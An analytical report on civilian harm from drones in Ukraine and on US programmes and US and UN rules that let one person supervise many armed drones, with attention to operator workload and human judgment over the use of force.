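From February 2022 to the end of April 2025, short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635, according to *Deadly Drones*. Most of the drones had live cameras. Russian attacks on territory held by Ukraine caused 89 percent of the casualties. *Deadly Drones* documents at least 237 attacks that killed or injured people in civilian cars and buses, and at least 29 attacks on ambulances and emergency crews. In some Russian videos from Kherson, the operator seemed to target the first moving vehicle in view.

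| Period | Killed | Injured | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | at least 580 | 3,000 | 48 killed, 250 injured |
| January and February 2026 | 107 | 430 | 54 killed, 215 injured |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | |

The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from UN News (2026). The worst month so far was June 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026). By October, short-range drones accounted for 19 percent of civilian casualties, and long-range missiles and drones for 55 percent, according to the mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). These are counts of victims, not flights, so they do not measure how often a drone attack harms a civilian.

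A separate UN body, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, examined intent in its May 2025 report, *They are hunting us*. It concluded that Russian forces in Kherson province had committed war crimes by attacking civilians, and murder as a crime against humanity. The commissioners had interviewed 91 residents and established where 124 videos were filmed. Most attacks took place in daylight. Some drone operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive.

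The operators could see whom they were attacking. In October 2024 a 68-year-old man near Kherson noticed a drone following his car. He got out, pulled at his grey hair to show he was old, and raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The operator dropped an explosive on him. The man survived and described the attack to the UN monitors.

Many of the Kherson attacks were deliberate, unlike the strike in Uruzgan, where more people or better connections might have corrected a mistake. Russian social media channels with links to the drone units published videos of the attacks and declared whole districts a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a target. A second person at the screen with the same orders would not have protected anyone. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that the attacks needed planning, personnel and equipment, and saw no sign that Russian authorities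 had tried to stop them. It later found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro River (*UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, 2025).

Price also affects which targets a force attacks. A Hellfire missile costs well over $100,000, which gives a force a reason not to use one on a cyclist. Small drones remove that reason because a flight costs $500, or less if the drone drops a grenade and returns.

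Some of the killings may have been careless rather than deliberate. About two-thirds of the drones' victims were men, compared with 50 to 55 percent for other weapons in Kherson region. The monitors suggest that operators may have assumed that men were soldiers. The gap may also exist because shells hit people indoors while drones mostly hit people outdoors, where men may spend more time in a dangerous area. But if the monitors are right, operators assumed that men were soldiers despite watching them on live video.

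Ukrainian operators also use drones with live video, and the monitors recorded 61 civilians killed and 282 injured by short-range drones in Russian-occupied territory up to April 2025. This lower toll is weak evidence of Ukrainian discipline, because the monitors have little access to the territory and had no Ukrainian footage to review. The commission could not corroborate Russia's allegations of Ukrainian attacks on civilians in Kherson province because Russia did not cooperate.

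A temporary ceasefire in October 2026 was a small natural test of how much orders matter. While it held around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson city, the monitors documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, although mines still hurt people. Casualties for the whole month were 6 killed and 105 injured. In April, Kherson city alone had 26 killed and 201 injured by all weapons, according to OHCHR (2026), the UN human rights office. The fall did not require a different number of operators, though the comparison is rough and the monitors say only that the ceasefire may partly explain it.

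### When the software makes the mistake

Even with these technologies, operators are still needed. A pilot can spare civilians only by seeing them in time and stopping the drone. Terminal guidance may leave the pilot unable to stop it. Swarm software may also make civilians less likely to be seen, because one operator approves an attack that three pilots, each with a camera, would once have carried out, and any of the three might have noticed a civilian near the target.

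A single misidentification can also do more damage. If the scouting drone marks the wrong building, two bombers with 25 small bombs each may attack it before anyone looks again. Fink and Westlake, who sell this kind of software, concede that autonomy can speed up the consequences of bad information, and write that a system that flies perfectly but hits the wrong target has failed. They recommend checking the intelligence before launch, since there may be little chance to correct it once communications fail. They also want NATO to define how recent and how well verified information must be before it can support an autonomous attack.

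That standard would work best against fixed positions, because a trench that soldiers have occupied for a month will probably still hold soldiers tonight. A check made before launch offers less protection on a road, where a car's occupants can change between flights. As the drones' range has grown from about 10 kilometres to 30, more roads and inhabited villages have come within it.

With swarm software, one operator who means to kill civilians could fly five bombers at once and terrorise more streets in Kherson than with a single drone. Makers could program drones to refuse to attack a marked ambulance, and Just Security calls on commercial manufacturers to build in safeguards against unlawful use. An army that approves of such attacks would have a strong reason to remove those safeguards. The Chinese company DJI forbade dealers to sell its drones for combat, yet they appear constantly in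 the Kherson videos.

An army that wants to restrain its drone operators can check their attacks with few extra staff, because the drones record them. The UN monitors recommend that both sides systematically review drone operations afterwards and change their tactics accordingly. If watching the last minutes of a flight and noting the target took six minutes, one reviewer could check 80 flights in an eight-hour day, the output of eight crews launching ten drones each. With crews of four, that is one extra post for every 32 people. Reviewers could also compare mistaken attacks by pilots flying one drone with those by operators running three or five.

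## Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The US military is buying two systems on the assumption that one person will supervise several unmanned vehicles in combat. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a jet drone that flies with a crewed fighter and takes orders from the fighter's pilot. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is software that lets one operator direct a group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles by speaking or typing. Ukrainian units want one person to control several drones because experienced pilots are scarce. The Air Force is short of pilots too, but it also wants more combat aircraft than it could afford if they were all crewed fighters.

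### 500 drones and no new pilots

The Air Force has ordered two CCA designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the aircraft should start entering service around the end of the decade and that the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032.

That goal is higher than the service's earlier plans, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force also wants 500 other drones to succeed the Reaper. With four aircraft and ten pilots per patrol, these would need 1,250 pilots, close to the 1,320 drone pilots the Air Force had in 2019. On paper, the 500 CCAs would need no extra pilots, because the people who direct them already fly fighters.

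In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, expected a CCA to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35. At about $90 million per F-35, that is about $22 million to $30 million. Four CCAs at $25 million each would cost $260 million less than four more F-35s.

The four F-35s would also need six pilots, based on Kwast's figure of 1.5 per crewed aircraft. The RAND Corporation, a research centre, estimated in 2019 that training one F-35 pilot costs about $10 million, so the six would cost $60 million to train and another $22 million to employ for twenty years at a captain's cost. Pilots account for about a quarter of the combined saving, and the cheaper aircraft for the rest. The comparison favours the CCA because it doesn't account for the CCA carrying fewer weapons and being unable to do everything an F-35 can.

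### Who works in a CCA squadron

General Kenneth Wilsbach, then the nominee for Air Force chief of staff, told senators in October 2025 that CCAs would have their own squadrons rather than join existing fighter squadrons, and would disperse to fly with crewed jets. He cautioned that the service still had "a lot of learning to do". *US Air Force drone wingmen to get own squadrons, chief nominee says* (Losey, 2025) also reports that the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve may form CCA squadrons.

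Most people in a CCA squadron will presumably maintain, load and launch the drones, since the pilots who direct them belong to other squadrons. When the Air Force picked Beale Air Force Base in California for its first CCA unit in 2025, it said the unit would need far fewer people than one with a similar number of other aircraft, because the drones would rarely have to fly in peacetime. Fighter squadrons fly most days largely because pilots need practice to keep their skills, and the drones' software doesn't.

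This saving applies only in peacetime. In a war, the drones would fly and need repairs every day, so the Air Force would have to find more maintainers quickly, and reservists could fill some of those jobs.

Dispersal also requires more people. Suppose servicing the drones at each base takes one specialist from each of ten trades on each of two shifts. A squadron at a single base needs 20 specialists, but one that splits the same drones among four bases needs 80.

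Fighter pilots get little practice directing drones that seldom fly, so they would have to do most of their practice in simulators. A simulator can give a pilot eight drones to direct on any day and make three of them fail. However, like the Patriot crews' drills, it can only reproduce failures that its programmers have thought of.

### Two, three or eight drones for each pilot

Kendall's early plan for 1,000 CCAs assumed two for each of 500 fighters. Trevithick cites later proposals of three to eight per fighter and says it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. The figure of eight is Lockheed Martin's claim about how many its technology would let a pilot control. The company makes the F-35 and wants to sell that technology.

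Actual flights have been more modest. In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single Fury. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave high-level directives and the drone's software determined how to carry them out, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The flight showed that the connection between the two aircraft works and that a pilot can give the drone orders without steering it. With only one drone, it could not test what happens when two require the pilot's attention at once.

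The F-22 and the F-35 each have one seat, so the person supervising the drones is also flying the fighter. If flying takes half of the pilot's attention, the 70 percent rule for operators' workload leaves 20 percent for the drones, or 12 seconds in every minute. That is four seconds per drone with three drones, and one and a half with eight. If deciding on an attack takes 15 seconds, a pilot with eight drones can make one such decision for each of them every ten minutes, and an air battle may be over in that time.

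The ratio of drones to fighters also determines how much the Air Force loses when an enemy shoots down a fighter. Directing 120 drones takes 40 fighters at three drones each, or 15 at eight each. Each fighter lost leaves three or eight drones without a supervisor, so the higher ratio gives the enemy more reason to target the fighters. Another pilot could take over those drones, but would then supervise up to 16. Otherwise, the drones must return to base or continue unsupervised.

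The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their pilots to be able to routinely pass control of drones to one another during operations. As with Norton's proposed civilian crews, the new supervisor might not know what the previous one had seen. The two may also come from different services and have never spoken.

### "Drowning people in the data"

On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a military simulation conference that information was already "literally overwhelming the ability of our operators" to do their jobs. He was speaking about operators in general, but for CCAs he expected the services to collect data from every available sensor and pass the result to one person who makes lethal decisions. "I think we risk drowning people in the data", he said, if the services connect everything without care.

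The warning is significant because Cropsey's office buys the drones. It came after the Air Force had ordered both designs into production, so the remedy will have to be software, training or a lower ratio.

Cropsey wants to make the decisions simple. Trevithick quotes his comparison with a mobile phone, a very complex device that anyone can operate by touch. The analogy works for steering a drone or sending it to an area, but it is less convincing for choosing targets. A phone is easy to use because it hides its inner workings, and the user usually loses a few seconds by making a mistake. A display that reduces conflicting sensor reports to a red symbol marked "hostile" is also easy to use, but it hides the kind of doubt that the Patriot crews needed to see.

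A good display could show uncertainty simply, for example by marking an object as unidentified or showing that two sensors disagree. This would slow some decisions, but Cropsey also wants decisions to be faster and more lethal. He did warn against speed for its own sake.

He also wants the trial and error to happen in the virtual world before anyone's life depends on it. The Air Force could use the same simulators to find its ratio of drones to pilots. It could give each pilot two, four and eight drones in turn, include airliners and civilian vehicles among the objects the drones encounter, and record wrong attacks as well as missed targets. A squadron of 20 pilots who each flew 30 simulated missions at each ratio would produce 600 results per ratio, more than most live trials could produce.

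It would also help if the supervisor didn't have to fly another aircraft. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan suggested to Wilsbach that CCAs could fly alongside the F-15EX fighter and the KC-46 tanker. The F-15EX has a second seat, where a crew member could watch the drones full-time. That adds a salary and a training bill for each fighter, but it might let one person safely supervise more drones than a lone pilot could.

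Civilians face little danger from a CCA that only fights other military aircraft over the sea. But the Air Force also wants CCAs to carry out strikes, and Anduril has checked that air-to-ground weapons fit the Fury. A fighter pilot directing such a strike would not have the time that Reaper crews have to watch a house, and might not have screeners either.

### What the Pentagon asked the software companies for

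The Orchestrator programme buys the layer between the operator and whatever vehicles the force already has, whereas the CCA programme buys particular aircraft. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced the contest on 13 January, with awards of up to $100 million. DIU's partners were the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over Replicator, an earlier drive to buy thousands of small drones quickly. Replicator had missed an important August goal, and Defense One (2026) saw the contest as a sign that the military was looking beyond bulk purchases to the harder problem of commanding drones from different makers.

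Companies had 12 days to apply. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that the guidance required winners to be ready for testing within ten days of learning they had won. Companies that failed one stage could not enter the next, and those that passed could move straight to follow-on contracts.

The news site NextGen Defense and Breaking Defense both describe the requirements, and DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) describes the later stages of the contest. Together they give a fairly detailed list of what the software has to do:

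- It must turn spoken or typed orders into instructions that the vehicles can carry out.
- It must work with existing vehicles of different kinds, with little modification to any of them.
- It must combine data from the whole group and coordinate the vehicles in real time.
- It must keep within limits that the operator sets.
- It must go on working when the link comes and goes, and without access to cloud computing.
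- It must show the operator realistically which links are working and what the vehicles are doing on their own.
- In later stages it must share information about targets and handle real vehicles from "launch to termination".

The launch announcement sets no limit on vehicles per operator, no acceptable error rate and no test of civilian safety, though testers may have applied such measures at some stage. The requirement to show which links are working does protect people on the ground, since its stated purpose is "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who wrongly believes that a drone will obey an order to stop may let it approach a crowded street.

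Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in the announcement that the human should always have a clear understanding "of what the system is doing and why". Testers can measure that understanding with a method that the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. They freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what is happening. An evaluator could ask what each vehicle is doing, where it will go next and what would make it attack, first with four vehicles, then with eight and sixteen. The number of vehicles at which operators start to answer incorrectly would be a defensible limit for that software and that task.

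On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced progress on the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) says the evaluation focused on whether operators could task, manage and understand different vehicles in complex conditions, and whether the technology could scale. The department promised to publish results once the contest ends. The stages were supposed to take about six months, so the contest appears to have overrun.

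### Orders in plain English

The guidance offered companies two sample orders. The first was for five vehicles to take up an "echelon left" formation. If the software gets this wrong, the operator sees vehicles in the wrong place and corrects them. The second was for vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

After the operator gives the order, the software still has to decide what counts as a threat. If a bus crosses the line an hour later and the link is down, nobody can correct the software if it misjudges the bus. The order also doesn't specify what the vehicles should do about a threat. A cautious system would ask for clarification when it receives the order, but the contest favors asking less, since its purpose is to let the software adapt a plan without constantly stopping for new instructions.

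Companies competing for the contract have set different limits on the use of artificial intelligence. OpenAI joined two of the selected companies, but its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were expected to work on the whole project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, even though its submission had succeeded.

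According to DroneDJ, several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that limiting generative AI to translation was critical because language models make errors. The limit removes some risks, since a model that only translates cannot pick a target on its own. But in Uruzgan, a crew did great damage just by passing on a message with one word added. Software that drops the word "unless" from an order, or attaches it to the wrong vehicle, could do similar damage.

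Pilots and air traffic controllers catch misheard orders by reading them back, and an orchestrator could do the same in a few seconds. This would catch "Line Delta" in place of "Line Bravo", but not a disagreement about the meaning of "threat", because both sides would use the same word.

Errors also spread further than they do when each vehicle has its own pilot, because an orchestrator that misinterprets one order may send twenty drones to the wrong place instead of one. If 500 operators each gave 100 orders a day and the software misinterpreted one in a thousand, it would make 50 errors a day, though most would be harmless. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 orders in a row without a mistake. They could run that many in a simulator at little expense, so a buyer has little reason not to ask for the error rate.

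The Orchestrator could also save money by requiring fewer operators, as multi-aircraft control promised, and cheaper ones, as Norton proposed. Breaking Defense explains that the software should, in theory, let one ordinary member of the forces command a group of vehicles without special training. If it works, a private could replace several trained operators, but would then have the supervisor's job that Hawley considered harder than operating a weapon by hand.

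### One person and 200 drones

Other countries have published larger figures. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a swarm from a military university and reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Singapore's armed forces flew more than 100 autonomous drones together during Exercise Wallaby, their exercise in Australia. NextGen Defense describes the swarm as the largest Singapore's forces had coordinated, but the number of drones doesn't show how many people supervised them.

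Large drone displays prove little about commanding a military swarm. DroneDJ notes that light shows typically follow programmed routes under central control. A military swarm has to share information and adapt when it loses drones, often without satellite navigation and while an enemy jams its links. Supervising a swarm is harder still. Looking at the video from each of 200 drones for five seconds would take a soldier almost 17 minutes, so the soldier would have to rely on software to choose what to look at.

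In 2025, Australia tested having an operator on board an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar aircraft, direct two real MQ-28 Ghost Bat drones and a simulated one without also having to fly the aircraft. China may be planning something similar with the two-seat version of its J-20 fighter, since many analysts expect the person in the back seat to direct drones.

Five days before it launched the Orchestrator contest, the US military held an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which a leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts can be true if the operator marked the tanks and the leader drone then found them again, but they give different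 impressions of who chose the targets.

| Date | Event | Directed by one person | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Australian radar aircraft | 2 real drones and 1 simulated | Flight demonstration |
| January 2026 | Swarm Forge | 4 drones | Demonstration against simulated tanks |
| January 2026 | Chinese military university | More than 200 drones | Claim on state television |
| October 2026 | F-22 and Fury | 1 drone | Flight test with simulated combat |

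These numbers are not directly comparable. The 200 drones in the Chinese claim flew as a group, whereas a CCA may have to fight separately from its neighbours. The US government would be mistaken to treat 200 as a record to beat, because neither the Chinese claim nor the American demonstrations included a rate of mistaken attacks.

### Buying the drones before training the people

Both purchases are part of a much larger drive to buy drones and autonomous systems, for which the Pentagon requested about $50 billion in 2026. The civilian-protection staff it had planned in 2022 would have cost less than 0.1 percent of that amount each year. Even a small part of the money could pay for many supervisors, analysts and test missions.

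The Drone Dominance Program buys the cheapest weapons in the drive, mostly small, single-use attack drones, and aims for more than 200,000 by 2027. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that a first competition led to orders for about 30,000, and that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more after a second competition in late summer 2026.

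Military operators flew 1,858 sorties in the second competition, using 23 types of drone from 19 companies. All 11 types tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first competition reached 10 kilometres. The longer range is a clear improvement for the soldiers who will use the drones, but it also puts more houses and roads within reach.

At Ukraine's pace, a thousand crews launching ten drones a day each would use up 200,000 drones in 20 days. With four people to a crew, that would take 4,000 people. The United States is not fighting such a war, so it can keep most of the drones in storage, but it has to train the crews before a war starts, and training also uses up drones.

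On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command, which will need legislation from Congress, is supposed to combine buying drones with using them. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that each military department will also introduce occupational specialities for unmanned warfare, because Hegseth wants "institutional knowledge and career paths" for the people who do it.

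A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It calls for direction to the services on robotics careers by 4 December, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. Max Strasiser, one of the memo's two signatories, also speaks for the Orchestrator programme, which he says will reduce operators' workload.

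Having the same command buy and use drones could correct bad staffing estimates faster. The Pentagon did not report a corrected staffing figure for the Marine Corps' Blackjack until 2022, four years after GAO had shown that squadrons were deploying with far more people than planned. A command that buys its own drones would hear about such errors directly. But it would also have a reason to accept low estimates, since budgeting for fewer supervisors leaves more money for drones. The independent cost estimate would therefore be more important, at least for purchases large enough to require one.

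The Pentagon had ordered or planned to buy about 90,000 small attack drones, and had put both CCAs into production, before the services were due to receive their direction on careers. A new speciality needs a syllabus, instructors and a first class of recruits, so few of its graduates are likely to reach units before the command opens.

The two parts of the plan also imply different answers about who should command a group of drones. The career fields are based on the assumption that unmanned warfare takes specialists with years of experience. If the Orchestrator succeeds, almost anyone should be able to command a mixed fleet. The services could combine the two by having specialists prepare the vehicles and set the limits within which ordinary soldiers give orders. The specialists would then need time to practise, which a job title does not guarantee. In 2015, Army units were sending drone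 operators to mow lawns even though the operators already had their own speciality.

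## Rules on human judgment and what they say about numbers

American law, Pentagon policy and the law of war set no limit on how many armed vehicles one person may supervise. But several rules require human judgment, testing or precautions, so a force that kept cutting supervisors would eventually break one of them. It is unclear how many it could cut before that happened, and senators and diplomats were still arguing over the wording of the rules in late 2026.

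### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how many people must be there to exercise that judgment.

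American diplomats told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable, because a crew defending a ship against ten incoming missiles can't deliberate over each one, while a crew watching a house usually can. But the flexibility makes the phrase hard to enforce. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A programme manager who gives one person twenty drones can therefore call that level of judgment appropriate.

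The directive's strictest control is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before units receive it, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. The review covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that protect a crewed ship from a missile salvo.

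Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, are also exempt from senior review. They may find possible targets, rank them, and steer themselves to the one the operator picks. Whether a programme needs a review therefore depends on who selects the target, not on how many vehicles each operator supervises. One person could approve attacks by twenty drones, with ten seconds for each, without the programme needing a review, but a single drone that selects its own targets needs one even if three people watch it for the whole flight.

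Other provisions require realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. A conscientious tester could use these provisions to expose overload by giving one operator the planned number of vehicles on a difficult mission. But the directive sets no passing standard for workload or mistaken attacks. A substantial change to an approved weapon's software, missions or types of target requires a new senior review, but increasing the number of vehicles per operator from four to eight does not by itself.

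One provision could even add to a supervisor's work. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or request instructions from the operator. If smoke delays twenty drones at once and they all request instructions, one supervisor must answer twenty requests. A force with few supervisors would do better to have the drones break off, which is also safer for civilians.

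The directive may soon change. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua summary of Washington Post reporting, describes a June 2026 memorandum in which President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. In late September, the 2023 version was still the latest public text. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that Trump was directing the military to adopt AI faster. If that was the same order, the revision is more likely to loosen the review than to limit the number of vehicles per operator.

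### The Senate committee's rules

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would write the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgment into law. Most of the wording came from a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

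The draft requires that autonomous weapons:

- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give the people controlling them enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

None of these requirements specifies a ratio of operators to vehicles. One person with a working stop button for fifty drones could satisfy the first. The requirement for manual control is harder to meet, because if a faulty software update forces ten drones into manual control at once, a single operator can fly only one of them. A regulator could derive a ratio from this by estimating how many vehicles might plausibly need manual control at the same time.

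The draft would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for such a provision. Under it, an overworked supervisor could take the blame without having had real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

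The committee's most useful idea for staffing may be an incident repository, which would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If each entry also recorded how many vehicles the operator was supervising, and the services logged the hours flown at each vehicle-to-operator ratio, analysts could compare incident rates across ratios. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

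The Senate committee's rules are not yet law and will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A newer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was ready for introduction on 8 December. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its procurement and research sections include a limit on cutting the Reaper fleet and "operational autonomy requirements" for crewless vessels, but none of their headings mentions human judgment or the number of vehicles per operator.

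### Precautions in attack

The law of war applies whatever Congress decides. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize harm to civilians, and call off the attack if they learn the target is civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

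"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A supervisor with eight drones and one minute may be unable to check each target properly, and could argue that a closer check was not feasible. The shortage of supervisors would then excuse the poor check. The people who bought a system with too few supervisor seats years earlier caused that shortage, but they did not plan or decide on any attack, so Article 57 does not easily apply to them.

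The duty to take feasible precautions covers the commander's choice of methods as well as the final look at the screen. A commander who knows that a single supervisor can't check eight targets at once can launch only four drones or stagger the attacks, and both precautions are feasible. On this reading, which seems the better one, the law limits how many drones a commander may use at once with the staff available. The limit is hard to enforce because it depends on what the commander knew about the supervisor's workload, and commanders won't know the workload if their force never measures it.

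The duty to call off an attack applies only once somebody has noticed civilians, so it also protects fewer people when one supervisor watches eight videos at once.

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to examine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Lawyers could treat "eight drones under one operator" as a method and ask whether it leaves the operator enough time to identify targets. A later change in that ratio is harder to bring under review. A UN draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recommends reviewing modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects and attacks targets, or its expected effects. Doubling the number of vehicles per operator does not change how the weapon selects and attacks targets, but it may well change the effects.

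### The UN talks

The draft came from a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so any country can block a text. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report with elements for a possible future agreement. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it.

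The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had asked delegates whether this always meant oversight during an attack or whether control beforehand could be enough. The answer matters for staffing because, if control beforehand is enough, one person can set the limits for a hundred drones in the morning and have no duties once they take off. On the final day, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey said for the record that the wording did not require constant direct control in every phase and set no new legal standard.

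American and Russian diplomats also had several safeguards removed that day, including requirements that systems be predictable and reliable, according to the reporting that Tan summarises. The International Committee of the Red Cross had singled out that provision in August, arguing that it helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice (ICRC (2026)). The Pentagon's own directive contains provisions similar to several that the Americans wanted removed.

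The most important deletion for staffing, also reported in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), was a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Each review takes a person's time. If it took two minutes, a supervisor who stayed within the 70 percent workload threshold could review at most 21 targets an hour, however many drones were flying. The text did not specify how long a review should take, so a force could have shortened it to a few seconds, but it would then have had to defend calling that a review.

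Human Rights Watch still considered the adopted text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)). In November, a conference of the convention's 128 parties declined to start negotiations. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether the result will be binding (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Russia resisted the word "negotiate" until about 3:30 a.m. (Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026)). The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared as well.

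### Limits on targets, time and area

In 2023 the experts concluded that states should limit the types of target these weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft added a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own. Such limits protect civilians, because a drone that must stop after half an hour has less time to encounter them, but they do not necessarily limit how much one person supervises.

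In this invented example, each drone may attack two targets within 30 minutes, in an area of five square kilometres, and every drone obeys.

| Drones under one supervisor | Possible attacks | Total area | Supervisor's time for each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 km² | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 50 km² | 90 seconds |
| 50 | 100 | 250 km² | 18 seconds |

The supervisor of fifty drones has 18 seconds for each attack, even when everyone obeys the limits. A limit on the number of attacks in the whole operation would work better. If an operation could include only ten attacks in the half hour, the supervisor would have three minutes for each, with ten drones or with fifty. The draft refers to "the scale of the operation", but a commander could still give the same supervisor two operations at once, so the limit has to apply to each supervisor to protect their attention.

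The characterisation that the experts adopted in September may help determine what counts as one weapon. It covers a "combination" of weapons and technology "operating together", so a swarm of fifty linked drones might count as one weapon. A limit of two attacks would then apply to all fifty together. But EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the wording leaves open which combinations qualify, since the links in a network can change during an operation. A force could also list the drones as fifty separate weapons.

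The characterisation does not seem to cover a system that attacks only a specific group the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The chair explained that the characterisation distinguishes such a group from a category of targets within which the system chooses. The convoy in Uruzgan was a specific group, and the people who identified it were wrong about who was in it.

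### What legal compliance costs

In *The economic calculus of fielding autonomous fighting vehicles*, Evan Wallach, an American judge and specialist in the law of war, examines how the cost of using machines to protect civilians influences whether designers build in the equipment that legal compliance requires, and in what form. He takes the legal principles as fixed and asks how limited state budgets affect compliance with them.

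Wallach explains that the operator of an ordinary weapon must tell civilians from fighters. A weapon that selects its own targets has to do this itself, which may take sophisticated sensors and enough computing power to process their data immediately. The commander's duties add further requirements. A vehicle must be programmed to follow the law, as human troops are trained to do, and the commander must be able to change its instructions to suit the area. The commander also needs something like a kill switch to control the vehicle, protected from enemy use, and an onboard recorder to find out about violations.

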